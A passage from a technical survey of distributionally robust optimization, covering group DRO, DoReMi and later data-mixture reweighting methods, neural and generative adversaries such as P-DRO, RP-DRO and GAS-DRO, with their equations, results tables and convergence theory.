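| Waterbirds, standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong parameter penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong parameter penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone makes ordinary training worse for the small group, because a network that cannot fit everything has to make errors somewhere, and minimising average loss puts them where there are few examples. The adversary changes which groups those errors fall on. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not help without stronger regularisation. This fits the results on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, where group DRO gained 17 points under standard settings. A plausible reason is that the weights still influenced the network early in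 training, before the losses vanished.

Another correction, from Sagawa and colleagues, directly targets the gap between training and test loss. It adds C/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples, because small groups overfit more. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a Waterbirds group of 56 pictures and 0.027 to the loss of a group a hundred times larger. The constant has no gradient in θ, so it affects training only through the group weights. On Waterbirds, the correction raised robust accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, robust accuracy rose by only about one point.

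Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, address the same gap by letting the data within each group shift too. Before each weight update, gradient ascent alters every example to raise its loss, with a penalty for large changes. The group's loss is then the penalised loss on the altered examples. The group losses can therefore still guide the adversary's reweighting even when the learner fits the original examples.

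These figures date from 2019, and the case for an adaptive adversary now looks weaker. Even then, much of the gain came from drawing every group equally often. After a wider search over settings, that fixed scheme reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%, and ordinary training 63.7% and 47.8%. Group DRO's lead was larger on a language task, where it reached 77.7%, against 64.8% for equal sampling and 66.4% for ordinary training. Thudi and Maddison describe existing group DRO methods as expensive and unstable, and cite a 2022 finding that training on balanced groups sometimes gives better worst-group accuracy.

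### A group that cannot be learned takes the weight

Language models mostly avoid the vanishing signal, because developers usually show them each text once and no model can predict text perfectly. They have a different problem, because some sources of text are harder to predict than others. Suppose source A is full of random strings, and the model's loss on it is 3.05 when the best possible loss is 3.0. On source B the model's loss is 1.8 and the best possible is 1.0. Almost all the room for improvement is in B. Yet if the two sources start with equal weight, one update on the raw losses with *b* = 1 gives A 78% of the weight, and five updates give it 99.8%. A group with many wrong labels, or the photographs from the broken camera described earlier, would gain weight in the same way.

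*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) first trains a small *reference model* in the ordinary way, then subtracts its loss from the learner's and reweights the sources by the difference, called the excess loss. If the reference model has losses of 3.0 on A and 1.2 on B, the excess losses are 0.05 and 0.6. One update now gives B 63% of the weight, and five updates give it 94%. A source gains weight when a model of the same size has learned it better than the learner has so far.

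The subtraction depends on the reference model's quality, and DoReMi's version can also overstate the excess loss. Because group DRO requires losses not to be negative, DoReMi replaces a negative excess with zero on each token (a word or piece of a word). If the learner's loss is one unit higher than the reference model's on half the tokens of a source and one unit lower on the other half, its true average excess is zero, but the average after this replacement is 0.5. A source on which the two models' token losses differ a lot can therefore keep gaining weight after the learner has matched the reference model overall.

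### DoReMi keeps the weights and discards the model

DoReMi has three stages:

1. Train the reference model, with 280 million parameters, on some starting mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the *proxy*, with group DRO on the excess losses. Each batch contains the sources in equal proportions, and the weights multiply their losses.
3. Average the weights over all the steps of stage 2, and train a much larger model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those fixed proportions.

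After each update to the source weights, DoReMi also mixes in 0.1% of the uniform distribution, so with 22 sources no weight can fall below about 0.00005. This floor matters because a multiplicative update raises a tiny weight slowly. Even from the floor, a source needs a total advantage of about 10 in excess loss before its weight is comparable to the leading source's.

Xie and colleagues keep only the average of the mixtures, which is always a valid mixture, so they avoid averaging a deep network's parameters, which can give a bad model. But the theory behind the averaging assumes convex losses, so it does not prove that this mixture is the best one for a language model.

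Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 sources. The large model had 8 billion parameters, and finding the source weights took 8% as much computation as training it. Compared with The Pile's default mixture, DoReMi raised average accuracy on five question-answering and reading tasks by 6.5 percentage points, and it reached the default's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The highest loss per token on any source fell from 1.71 to 1.46.

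DoReMi raised general web text from 11% to 61% of the mixture and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Loss still fell on all 22 sources, including those it cut most. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that what the model learns from the rest carries over to them.

DoReMi's gains were smaller when Xie and colleagues gave the adversary only the proxy's raw loss, which favours the hardest sources, or only the reference model's loss, which favours the easiest, instead of the excess loss. On a second collection, which had eight sources, DoReMi's first mixture did about as well as equal proportions. A second round, which used the first mixture to train a new reference model, produced a mixture that did as well as proportions other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

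DoReMi's min-max training produced useful data weights, but the model trained in the process, called the proxy, did not always perform well. At 280 million parameters, the proxy beat a normally trained model of the same size on 19 of 22 sources. At 1 billion parameters, it lost on all 22, and its worst-source loss was 2.11 against 1.94. The larger proxy also favoured a different collection of web text, which Xie and colleagues took as a sign of several local solutions. A 1-billion-parameter model trained normally with the larger proxy's weights still beat one trained on the default mixture on 19 sources. The final model's success therefore shows that the mixture is useful, but not that the alternating updates converged to a robust learner.

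### What later methods keep of the game

Later methods differ on whether the mixture should change while the final model trains. Bayesian Domain Reweighting (ByDoRe), from *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (July 2026), and Thudi and Maddison's MixMax both fix the mixture before that training starts, as DoReMi does. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) adjusts it during training. DRMoET, from *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026), also updates its weights during training, but it weights parts of the model instead of sources of text.

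| Method | What raises a weight | Weights while the final model trains |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | High loss | Change at every step |
| DoReMi | High loss relative to a reference model | Fixed |
| ByDoRe | Lower loss on validation text | Fixed |
| MixMax | A higher best-possible loss for the whole mixture | Fixed |
| GRAPE | Slow progress on a target task, or usefulness for such a task | Change every 100 steps |
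| DRMoET | High recent loss in one part of the model | Change at every step |

### Oscillating weights and the cost of averaging

In the ByDoRe experiments, DoReMi's weights fluctuate sharply throughout a run. The paper attributes this to one-pass training, where every batch is new text and the measured losses are noisy. The exponential update is sensitive to this noise because it adds every measurement to the logarithm of a weight. If the gap between two sources carries random noise of size 0.05 per step, and *b* = 1 as in DoReMi, the accumulated error after 400 steps is about 1, which alone changes the ratio of the two weights by a factor of 2.7. Averaging smooths this out, but only over a long run.

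ByDoRe treats the mixture as uncertain, using a small network to map the current loss on each source to a probability distribution over mixtures. The algorithm draws the mixture for the next batch from this distribution, and the network learns to favour mixtures that lower the loss on validation text. This gives smooth weights but removes the adversary, because the model and the network are both trained to lower the loss and nothing protects the worst source.

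In the main comparison, 1-billion-parameter models were each trained on 150 billion tokens from a different mixture. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, ByDoRe's mixture scored 48.50%, DoReMi's 47.94% and The Pile's default 45.75%. General web text alone scored 47.83%, close to DoReMi. On a narrower task with two sources of text, ByDoRe scored 38.35% and DoReMi 38.18%. The tables have no error bars, and differences this small could be noise. The difference in computation is much clearer, since DoReMi used about 87 times as much as ByDoRe to find its weights. The results are therefore stronger evidence against DoReMi's efficiency than against its mixture. They provide little evidence about robustness, because the comparison does not report the loss on the worst source.

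Xie and colleagues suspected that DoReMi's larger proxy did badly because multiplying losses by weights trains a model less well than sampling more text from the favoured sources. The same ByDoRe experiments are consistent with this, since sampling each batch in the chosen proportions gave a markedly lower validation loss than weighting the losses.

MixMax finds the hardest mixture of groups without training a learner against it. It trains one model per group and combines their predictions to estimate how well the best possible model would do on any mixture, then uses exponentiated gradient steps to find the mixture on which the best possible model does worst. For cross-entropy and squared error, this search is a concave maximisation problem over the mixture weights alone, so the weights cannot cycle against a learner. The final model is either trained on the resulting mixture or formed by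 combining the group models' predictions.

Thudi and Maddison compared the methods on sequences of four symbols from three random processes. MixMax's mixture gave the lowest worst-group loss at every level of similarity between the processes, beating DoReMi's mixture and equal proportions. The average weights from group DRO did about as well as equal proportions. On tables of census data and face attributes, MixMax improved worst-group accuracy over balancing by up to 3.2 percentage points.

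When the groups contain different kinds of input, MixMax has to estimate how likely each input is in each group, which is hard for images. It also solves the raw worst-group problem, so it doesn't protect against unlearnable groups. If sources A and B in the earlier example are easy to tell apart, the hardest mixture consists entirely of A.

### Weights that move with the final model

GRAPE separates the data that the model trains on from the tasks it should do well on. The adversary sets weights on the target tasks, and a second set of weights, on the training sources, is set to help the learner. A task gains weight when the model's loss on it is falling slowly relative to its current value. A source gains weight when a gradient step on its text would lower the loss on the tasks with high weight. Fan and colleagues update both sets of weights every 100 steps, which adds about 15% to the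 gradient computations in their setting. The method needs no reference model.

A 700-million-parameter model trained with GRAPE averaged 49.6% across six reasoning tests, against 48.1% with equal source weights, and it matched the equal-weight score with about 40% fewer tokens. The comparison with DoGE, an earlier method, comes closest to isolating the adversary's contribution, because DoGE also adapts the source weights but treats all tasks equally. GRAPE scored 0.8 points higher than DoGE at that size and 1.7 points higher at 125 million parameters.

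Relative progress is not a full substitute for excess loss. Fan and colleagues chose it because it allows for differences in difficulty between tasks, but a task already at its lowest achievable loss makes no progress, so it gets the lowest possible score and attracts weight, as unlearnable groups do. They report that the larger model's weights concentrated on a single difficult task late in training, while the smaller model's stayed spread out. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to conflicts between tasks, but a task close to its lowest achievable loss would produce the same pattern.

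DRMoET applies the idea inside a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Teng and colleagues treat each expert as a group and assign it a share of each token's loss according to how strongly it contributed. They smooth each expert's loss over many steps and raise the weights of experts with high losses. They aim to improve the experts that the router rarely favours, so that poor routing does less harm.

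The weight update resembles group DRO's but adds the losses to the old weights, rather than to their logarithms, before exponentiating. With losses of 1.0 and 0.2 and a step size of 1, both rules give the harder group a weight of 0.69 after the first update. That weight then approaches 1 under group DRO but settles at 0.80 under the new rule, because the new rule has a built-in penalty on uneven weights. The penalty is very strong at the small step sizes that Teng and colleagues use. With a step size of 0.01, two experts whose smoothed losses differ by 1 end up with weights about 1% apart. Their convergence theorem allows an error of up to log E/η per layer in approximating the worst-expert objective, for E experts and step size η. For 64 experts and η = 0.01, this bound is 416, while the losses are between 2 and 3 per token.

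On a model with 10.3 billion parameters, DRMoET raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7%. In a smaller model, it cut the spread of losses between experts by over 8%. When Teng and colleagues forced that model to use middle-ranked experts, its loss rose by 3.89, compared with 4.06 for the standard model.

One ablation helps to separate the adversary's effect from that of the rest of the method. With the smoothing parameter set to 1, the smoothed losses stay at their starting value of zero, so all experts keep equal weights. This version averaged 61.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 61.0% for standard training and 62.6% for the full method. The adversary appears to account for most of the gain over standard training. But another smoothing setting, under which the weights do move, scored only 61.5%, so part of the difference may be chance.

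## What happens when the adversary is itself a neural network?

Group weights protect only groups defined in advance. Labelling every tweet in a data set with its author's dialect is expensive and intrusive, and often nobody knows beforehand which subgroup a model will fail on. A neural network can serve as the adversary without such labels if it is trained to pick out the kinds of example on which the learner's loss is high. But the resulting game is harder, the two-timescale theorem does not cover it, and the network may model the data badly.

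### A language model as the adversary

The adversary in P-DRO (parametric DRO), which Michel and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a generative model that gives a probability p_φ(x) to every possible example x, here a sentence with its label. They first fit this model to the training data, obtaining parameters φ₀, and then update it to give more probability to examples on which the learner does badly, subject to the KL penalty described earlier.

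The obvious way to train the learner would be to sample sentences from the adversary. But the learner would then see nothing except what the adversary produces, and if that turned into nonsense or acquired wrong labels, the learner would fit the nonsense. P-DRO avoids this with *importance weights*. The learner trains on real examples and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{p_\phi(x)}{p_{\phi_0}(x)}\,\ell(\theta; x)\right]$$

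A sentence that has become three times as probable under the adversary since the start of the game gets a weight of 3. The exact weight would divide by the sentence's real probability p(x), but p(x) is unknown, so the probability under the initial adversary is used instead. All the weights equal 1 at the start, so the first step is identical to ordinary training.

The adversary's own update needs more surgery. Its penalised objective can be rewritten as

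$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\phi}[\ell(\theta; x)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi \,\|\, p) = -\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi \,\|\, q^*) + \text{constant}$$

where q* is the closed-form best reply, proportional to p(x)·e^(ℓ/τ), and the constant does not depend on φ. The adversary should therefore move as close to q* as its architecture allows. Following this gradient requires sampling from the adversary, which gives very noisy estimates, and it again requires p(x). Michel and colleagues swap the two arguments of the divergence and minimise KL(q*‖p_φ) instead. Up to a constant, this equals

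$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[e^{\ell(\theta; x)/\tau}\,\log p_\phi(x)\right]$$

with Z the normaliser, which the method estimates over several recent minibatches. This is the ordinary training loss of a language model, except that examples on which the learner does badly count for more. Both players now train on real data.

The swap changes the answer whenever the adversary cannot represent q* exactly. The original direction penalises putting weight where q* has little, so a limited adversary concentrates on one hard region. The reversed direction penalises missing any region where q* has weight, so the adversary spreads out. Suppose q* consists of two narrow clusters, with 60% of its weight around 3 and 40% around −3, and the adversary is a bell curve of fixed width. The original objective puts the curve's centre near 3, while the reversed one puts it at the mean, 0.6, where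 there may be no data. Michel and colleagues call the swap a crude approximation. It also means that the players no longer share one objective, so guarantees for gradient descent-ascent on a min-max problem no longer apply.

They tested how much the changes help on a problem small enough to train the original game directly. The data are 10,000 points in the plane from two domains, one fifty times as common as the other, and each domain has its own boundary between the classes. The learner is a linear classifier, which cannot fit both domains, and the adversary is a Gaussian whose mean is its only trainable parameter.

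| Training method | Average accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.66% | 49.75% |
| Plain min-max training | 49.97% | 49.85% |
| Min-max with a KL limit | 76.63 ± 9.93% | 58.41 ± 9.25% |
| Reversed KL loss for the adversary | 76.97 ± 0.43% | 64.32 ± 1.31% |

The ranges are standard deviations over ten runs, and the last two rows show the best of four settings. Plain min-max training diverged every time and ended at chance level. The KL limit prevented this, but the result still depended heavily on the random seed. The reversed loss raised robust accuracy by another six points and cut the standard deviation to a seventh. This is probably because, for this adversary, the reversed loss is quadratic with a single minimum at the loss-weighted mean of the real points. The adversary therefore has one target at any moment, and that target stays within the region where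 the data lie.

On real text, P-DRO's gains on the worst group were substantial but uneven. Michel and colleagues added the word "so" to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones in a collection of film reviews. An ordinary classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of a bad review, and scored 95.1% on average but 2.2% on its worst group. P-DRO raised the worst-group score to 35.0% and lowered the average to 84.2%. Closed-form KL weights, computed within each minibatch, reached 28.1% on the worst group, and group DRO with the four groups known reached 67.7%. On 25,000 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, with groups defined by dialect and label, P-DRO scored 69.1% on the worst group, against 53.2% for ordinary training and 74.5% for group DRO.

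The quality of the generative model mattered less than one might expect. A small recurrent network, whose perplexity on the reviews was more than four times as high as the standard transformer adversary's, produced a learner with a robust accuracy of 43.7%. The transformer produced one with 35.0%, although with a standard deviation of 9.4. Michel and colleagues credit the importance weights, since a bad generator can only give real sentences the wrong weights.

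Results were most sensitive to the adversary's learning rate. With checkpoints chosen using the known groups, robust validation accuracy was 45.1% at a rate of 0.00001, 50.4% at 0.0001 and 38.7% at 0.001. Changing the penalty weight τ tenfold in either direction kept accuracy between 50.0% and 50.9%. The theorems for concave adversaries require a fast adversary, but the highest learning rate gave the lowest accuracy here. However, the model and the adversary used different optimisers, so the ratio of their learning rates is not strictly comparable to the ratio in the theory.

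### Which checkpoint to keep

Ordinary training saves checkpoints periodically and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. That rule doesn't work here, because min-max training sacrifices average performance for worst-case performance. On the film reviews, choosing the checkpoint with the best average accuracy gave a robust validation accuracy of 0%.

The right score would be the worst-case loss Φ of each checkpoint, but finding it means training a new adversary against every one of them. Michel and colleagues noticed that the run has already produced a collection of adversaries. Their rule, which they call Minmax, saves the adversary along with the learner at every evaluation, scores every saved learner against every saved adversary on the validation set, and keeps the learner whose worst score is best:

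$$\min_{t}\ \max_{s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\phi_s}(x_i)}{p_{\phi_0}(x_i)}\,\ell(\theta_t; x_i)$$

Suppose that one saved adversary leaves the minority at 5% of the data and another raises it to 46%. Model A from the first section has errors of 6.8% and 29.8% against these two adversaries, and model B has errors of 10.1% and 10.9%. The average-accuracy rule uses only the first adversary and keeps A. Minmax uses each model's higher error, 29.8% for A and 10.9% for B, and keeps B.

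The penalty on the adversary is soft, so some saved adversaries end up too far from the data to be a fair test. The rule discards any whose estimated KL divergence exceeds log 10. An adversary that concentrates evenly on a fraction α of the data has a divergence of log(1/α), so this threshold allows it to concentrate on any tenth of the validation set. A variant that uses less memory keeps only the best learner so far and stores each adversary as a list of weights on the validation examples. A run with 50 evaluations then needs two copies of the learner instead of 50.

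| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Robust validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best average accuracy | 0.0% |
| Minmax, all adversaries | 25.2 ± 13.0% |
| Minmax, distant adversaries discarded | 31.3 ± 10.1% |
| The same, keeping only the best learner so far | 32.2 ± 11.2% |
| Best accuracy on the known worst group | 51.0 ± 5.0% |

The rule recovers about 60% of what knowing the groups would give. It can test a learner only against the adversaries visited in that run, so it misses any weakness that none of them found. This probably explains part of the remaining gap.

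The choice of checkpoint also accounts for a good share of the adversary's apparent benefit. On a second set of 100,000 tweets, Michel and colleagues found that using group labels on the validation set to choose the checkpoint raised robust accuracy from 19.6% to 34.1% for ordinary training and from 30.3% to 47.6% for P-DRO. P-DRO's advantage is 13.5 points when both checkpoints are chosen with group labels, but it would appear to be 28 points if only P-DRO's were.

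### A network that outputs weights

A generative model is a heavy tool for assigning weights. It has to work out the probability of a whole sentence when the learner needs only a ratio, and for images such models were too slow to try. RP-DRO, which Michel and colleagues published in 2022, drops the generative model. Its adversary is a network of the same kind as the classifier that reads an example and its label and outputs a single score f_φ(x). The weights come from the scores in the minibatch:

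$$w_i = \frac{e^{f_\phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f_\phi(x_j)}}$$

The division makes the weights sum to one, as a generative model's probabilities do automatically. Otherwise, the adversary could raise the objective by increasing every weight, without changing which data it favours. The division also means that adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Two examples with scores 0 and 1 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and so do two examples with scores 10 and 11. The adversary maximises the weighted loss minus the KL penalty, τΣwᵢ log wᵢ. The model and the adversary each take one gradient step at a time, both computed from the parameters before the update. The only setting the method adds that needs tuning is τ.

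Small batches weaken the adversary, as with other minibatch weights. On the film reviews, robust accuracy rose from 37.5% with batches of 4 to 41.7% with 16 and 44.2% with 64.

Michel and colleagues compared the methods on the film reviews, the larger tweet set, and the Waterbirds and CelebA pictures. The figures are robust test accuracies averaged over five runs:

| Data set | Ordinary training | Closed-form KL weights | P-DRO | RP-DRO | Group DRO, groups known |
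|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2.2% | 28.1% | 35.0% | 50.7% | 67.7% |
| Tweets | 19.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 55.2% |
| Waterbirds | 68.3% | 72.2% | Too slow | 73.5% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 43.3% | Too slow | 55.8% | 89.2% |

On the tweets, RP-DRO nearly matched a method that uses group labels, but it helped much less on the images. Its lead over the closed-form weights on Waterbirds was smaller than its standard deviation of three points, and on CelebA it fell 33 points short of group DRO. Average accuracy dropped by 3 to 9 points on three of the data sets and did not drop on Waterbirds.

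The first column again understates how well ordinary training can do. In the batch-size test, ordinary training on the same film reviews had a robust accuracy of 33.0%, not 2.2%, compared with 44.2% for RP-DRO at the same batch size. The two baselines probably differ because the experiments chose their checkpoints differently. If so, the adversary itself adds about 11 points on that task, close to P-DRO's margin on the tweets.

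### Why not use the exact worst case?

A neural adversary can at best approximate the closed-form KL weights, which solve the adversary's problem exactly, yet it gives better learners. Michel and colleagues propose that this is because the exact weights depend only on the loss, so a mislabelled example, which has a high loss, gets a high weight. At τ = 1, an example with a loss of 3 weighs about 12 times as much as one with a loss of 0.5, whether it belongs to a neglected group or is mislabelled. A network computes the weight from the example's content, and it learns a pattern that many hard examples share more readily than scattered, unrelated mistakes.

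They tested this by replacing the labels of randomly chosen film reviews with random labels. Replacing 10% of the labels makes about 5% wrong, since a random label is right half the time. At that level, the closed-form methods' average accuracy fell from about 85% to 65%, while RP-DRO's fell by about 5 points. When 50% were replaced, every method performed at chance. The comparison used one setting per method and measured average rather than robust accuracy.

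The weights on individual reviews are consistent with this explanation. An ordinary classifier fails on positive reviews that begin with "so", which make up 2.5% of the data. Early in training, these reviews made up 9% of the top tenth of validation reviews ranked by loss, but 26% of the top tenth ranked by the weight RP-DRO's adversary gave them.

A large enough network trained for long enough should still reproduce the exact weights, noise included. Michel and colleagues suggest that the adversary never does so because it takes only one step for each step of the learner, so its target keeps moving. This incomplete optimisation would then act as a form of regularisation.

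### Too many adversary steps

To check, they let the adversary take between 1 and 100 steps for every learner step. They used a small problem like the earlier one, with a linear classifier as the learner and three adversaries: a linear model and networks with two and four hidden units. Robust accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and it fell most for the largest adversary. With one adversary step per learner step, every run with the linear adversary reached the point where the two domains have equal accuracy, but training did not converge with 100 adversary steps.

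The regularisation hypothesis predicts this fall, but the failure to converge suggests a simpler cause. In the penalised test game, a learner facing a perfect adversary diverged at a much weaker coupling than one that alternated single steps with its adversary. A well-trained adversary changes a lot in response to each learner update, so a learning rate that was safe before can become too large. If the learner's rate stayed the same while the adversary took more steps, instability alone could produce these curves. Lowering the learner's rate as the adversary's steps increase would separate the two explanations. Robust accuracy should recover if the cause is instability, and stay low if a fully trained adversary really does generate useless data.

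Michel and colleagues themselves lean towards the stability explanation in the linear case. They argue that the game is then convex-concave, so any run that converges must reach a true equilibrium, and extra steps can only do harm by preventing convergence. But the weights are exponentials of the adversary's parameters, and the objective need not be concave in those parameters. With two examples, for instance, the weight on the harder one is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores, which is convex in its lower half. For the larger adversaries, they report that some runs are unstable and others end at worse solutions.

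They summarise the finding as a case for "simultaneous gradient updates", but the experiment varied how many steps the adversary takes per turn and did not compare simultaneous with alternating single steps. It is evidence against nested loops with a fixed learner learning rate, but not against letting the learner use the adversary's newest parameters.

### Moving the data instead of reweighting it

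P-DRO and RP-DRO can only change how much existing examples count. To represent data that the training set lacks, the adversary has to alter examples or make new ones. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, describe the adversary as a *transport map* T, a function that moves every example x to a new place T(x). The objective is

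$$\min_\theta\ \max_T\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ell(\theta; T(x))\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[d(x)^2\big]$$

Here d(x) is the distance from x to T(x), so the penalty grows with the square of the distance that an example travels. A larger γ means a looser leash. For a fixed learner each example can be handled separately, and the older approach does exactly that. It finds the best new position for every example in an inner loop and then takes a learner step. Cheng and colleagues replace the inner loop with one gradient step and store the positions between rounds:

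```
TRANSPORT-MAP GDA
v[i] = x[i] for every training example i
repeat:
    pick a batch of examples
    h[i] = ∇v ℓ(θ; v[i]) − (v[i] − x[i])/γ     # for each i in the batch
    g    = average of ∇θ ℓ(θ; v[i]) over the batch
    v[i] = v[i] + b·h[i]
    θ    = θ − a·g
    adjust a network so that its output for x[i] is close to v[i]
```

If the loss rises at a steady rate of 1 as an example moves to the right, the example settles at a distance γ from its start. With γ = 0.5 and b = 0.2, its distance from the start is 0.2, 0.32 and 0.39 after the first three rounds, and it approaches 0.5.

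The adversary is the list of stored positions. The neural network in the last line only learns to imitate it, so that one can later apply the same kind of shift to examples outside the training set. This avoids the trouble with neural adversaries, because the min-max objective does not depend on the network's parameters.

It also makes a convergence theorem possible. Cheng and colleagues assume that the gradients of the loss change by at most ℓ₀ per unit of distance, that Φ is bounded below, and that for every θ and almost every x the penalised loss has a single best position and satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ. With L = ℓ₀ + 1/γ and κ = L/μ, simultaneous steps then reach an ε-stationary point of Φ in O(κ²L/ε²) steps. The timescale ratio is of order κ², as in the two-timescale theorem of Lin and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues expect the proof to extend to alternating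 steps with minor changes.

The guarantee weakens as γ grows, because the penalty on the adversary weakens. With ℓ₀ = 1 and γ below 1, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the adversary's problem is strongly concave with μ = 1/γ − 1. At γ = 0.5, κ is 3 and the timescale ratio is of order 9. At γ = 0.9, κ is 19 and the ratio is of order 361. From γ = 1 onwards, strong concavity can fail, and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition has to be assumed. The theorem also treats T as an arbitrary function on the whole data distribution, so it covers neither the error from a finite sample nor the network that imitates T.

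A companion result covers the case where the learner updates faster than the adversary. It assumes that the loss, averaged over the moved data, curves upwards in θ for every map the algorithm visits. It also has the adversary commit to a distribution before the learner responds, and for neural networks this problem can have a different solution from the one where the learner commits first.

The experiments compare the single-loop method directly with the nested loop on a regression problem with 200 points in the plane. Both methods started from the same place and reached the same solution, the single-loop method in 751 learner steps and the nested one in 752. To update the adversary, the nested method made 1,078 passes over the data and the single-loop method made 751. The difference was not larger because the nested method started each inner search from the previous positions. The first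 round needed up to eight passes, but late in training one was usually enough, so the nested loop had in effect become a single loop. With γ = 1, the single-loop method took 640 learner steps and the nested one 643. The extra adversary steps neither helped nor harmed training on this problem.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on compressed versions of handwritten digits and small photographs. The gradients shrank steadily even though both players used the same learning rate, and the researchers suggest that the separation into a fast and a slow player may be an artefact of the proof. The experiments are mainly evidence of convergence, since they track gradient sizes and show the altered images but don't establish that the learner copes better with shifted data. The adversary network also moved some test digits towards the shape of a different digit, and no classifier should do well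 on a "4" that has become a "9" but keeps its old label. The penalty limits how far an image moves but doesn't ensure that its label still fits.

### Generators that produce new examples

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, return to a generative adversary but let the learner train on its output. As in their *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), they use a *diffusion model*, which generates data by removing noise from random numbers in many small steps. The newer method, GAS-DRO, also works with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each example to a few numbers and generates new examples by decoding random ones.

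The generator's training loss on the real data must stay below a budget. This bounds KL(p‖p_φ), the KL divergence in the opposite direction from P-DRO's penalty. P-DRO's penalty rules out anything outside the real distribution, but KL(p‖p_φ) is infinite only if the adversary can no longer produce something that the real distribution contains, so the bound allows new examples.

The loss is hard to differentiate through the whole sampling process, so the method borrows from reinforcement learning and rewards the generator for samples on which the learner does badly. A multiplier on the training-loss term rises whenever the generator exceeds its budget and falls otherwise. Each learner update follows an inner loop that trains the generator for a full round. Wen and Yang prove that the learner approaches a stationary point of a smoothed Φ, up to an error from the inner loop that shrinks as 1/√K,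 where K is the number of multiplier updates. The bound has no term for a generator that gets stuck at a poor solution, which amounts to assuming that this doesn't happen.

One study trained a small network to forecast the carbon intensity of electricity in California and tested it on 14 datasets from other years and regions. The comparison included DRAGEN, an earlier method that shifts the compressed codes of a VAE.

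| Method | Average squared error | Error on the worst test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 s |
| Ordinary training with generated data added | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 s |
| Closed-form KL weights | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 s |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 s |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 s |
| GAS-DRO, VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 s |
| GAS-DRO, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 s |

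The second row matters most for judging the adversary, because adding generated data without an adversary already cut the error by 40%, nearly all of P-DRO's gain. Training the generator against the learner cut the error by another 40%.

Halving the width of the diffusion model that serves as GAS-DRO's adversary raised the average error from 0.0163 to 0.0178 and the worst from 0.0509 to 0.0608. The opposite happened with P-DRO's small recurrent network and in the toy test of RP-DRO, where larger adversaries did not help. One difference is that GAS-DRO's learner trains on the generator's output, so a better generator gives it better data, whereas a reweighting adversary only has to rank real examples. The budget also matters, because a small one keeps the generator too close to the training data and a large one prepares the learner for data it will not encounter.

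A limit on KL(p‖p_φ) is also weaker than it looks, because a generator that reproduces the real data 90% of the time and produces junk the other 10% has a divergence of at most log(1/0.9), about 0.11, however large the learner's loss on the junk. This may explain why GAS-DRO did badly in a later test in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026). The learner in that test uses real sales records to decide how much of each of 20 products a shop should order each day, and the shop loses money on both unsold goods and missed sales. Orders based on an ordinary forecast cost 1,230 a day on average, while GAS-DRO's cost 1,712 because it ordered a third more stock to guard against extreme demand.

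Their own method limits how far the adversary's samples can lie from those of the original generator. It measures this with the *Sinkhorn divergence*, which approximates how far one set of points must move to match the other, so even a few samples far from the real data increase it substantially. The method needs only samples from the original generator, which can therefore be a black box. It reduced the shop's cost by 2%, to 1,203, compared with a 1.4% reduction from simple perturbations of the sampled outcomes. The gain was larger for a simulated robot crossing a space among pedestrians, whose movements were predicted by a generative model. Collisions fell from 22 to 11 in 200 attempts, but the robot failed to arrive five times, where before it had always arrived.

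The algorithm again uses a nested loop, taking many adversary steps before each change in the decision. The convergence theorem assumes that the inner search finds the best generator every time. It also assumes that the loss is convex in the decision, which is true for the shop but not for the robot. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee includes an error that more steps do not remove. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to their method of proof rather than to the algorithm.

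## What happens when the adversary alters each input?

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person. *Adversarial training* counters this by training the model on the altered copies. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

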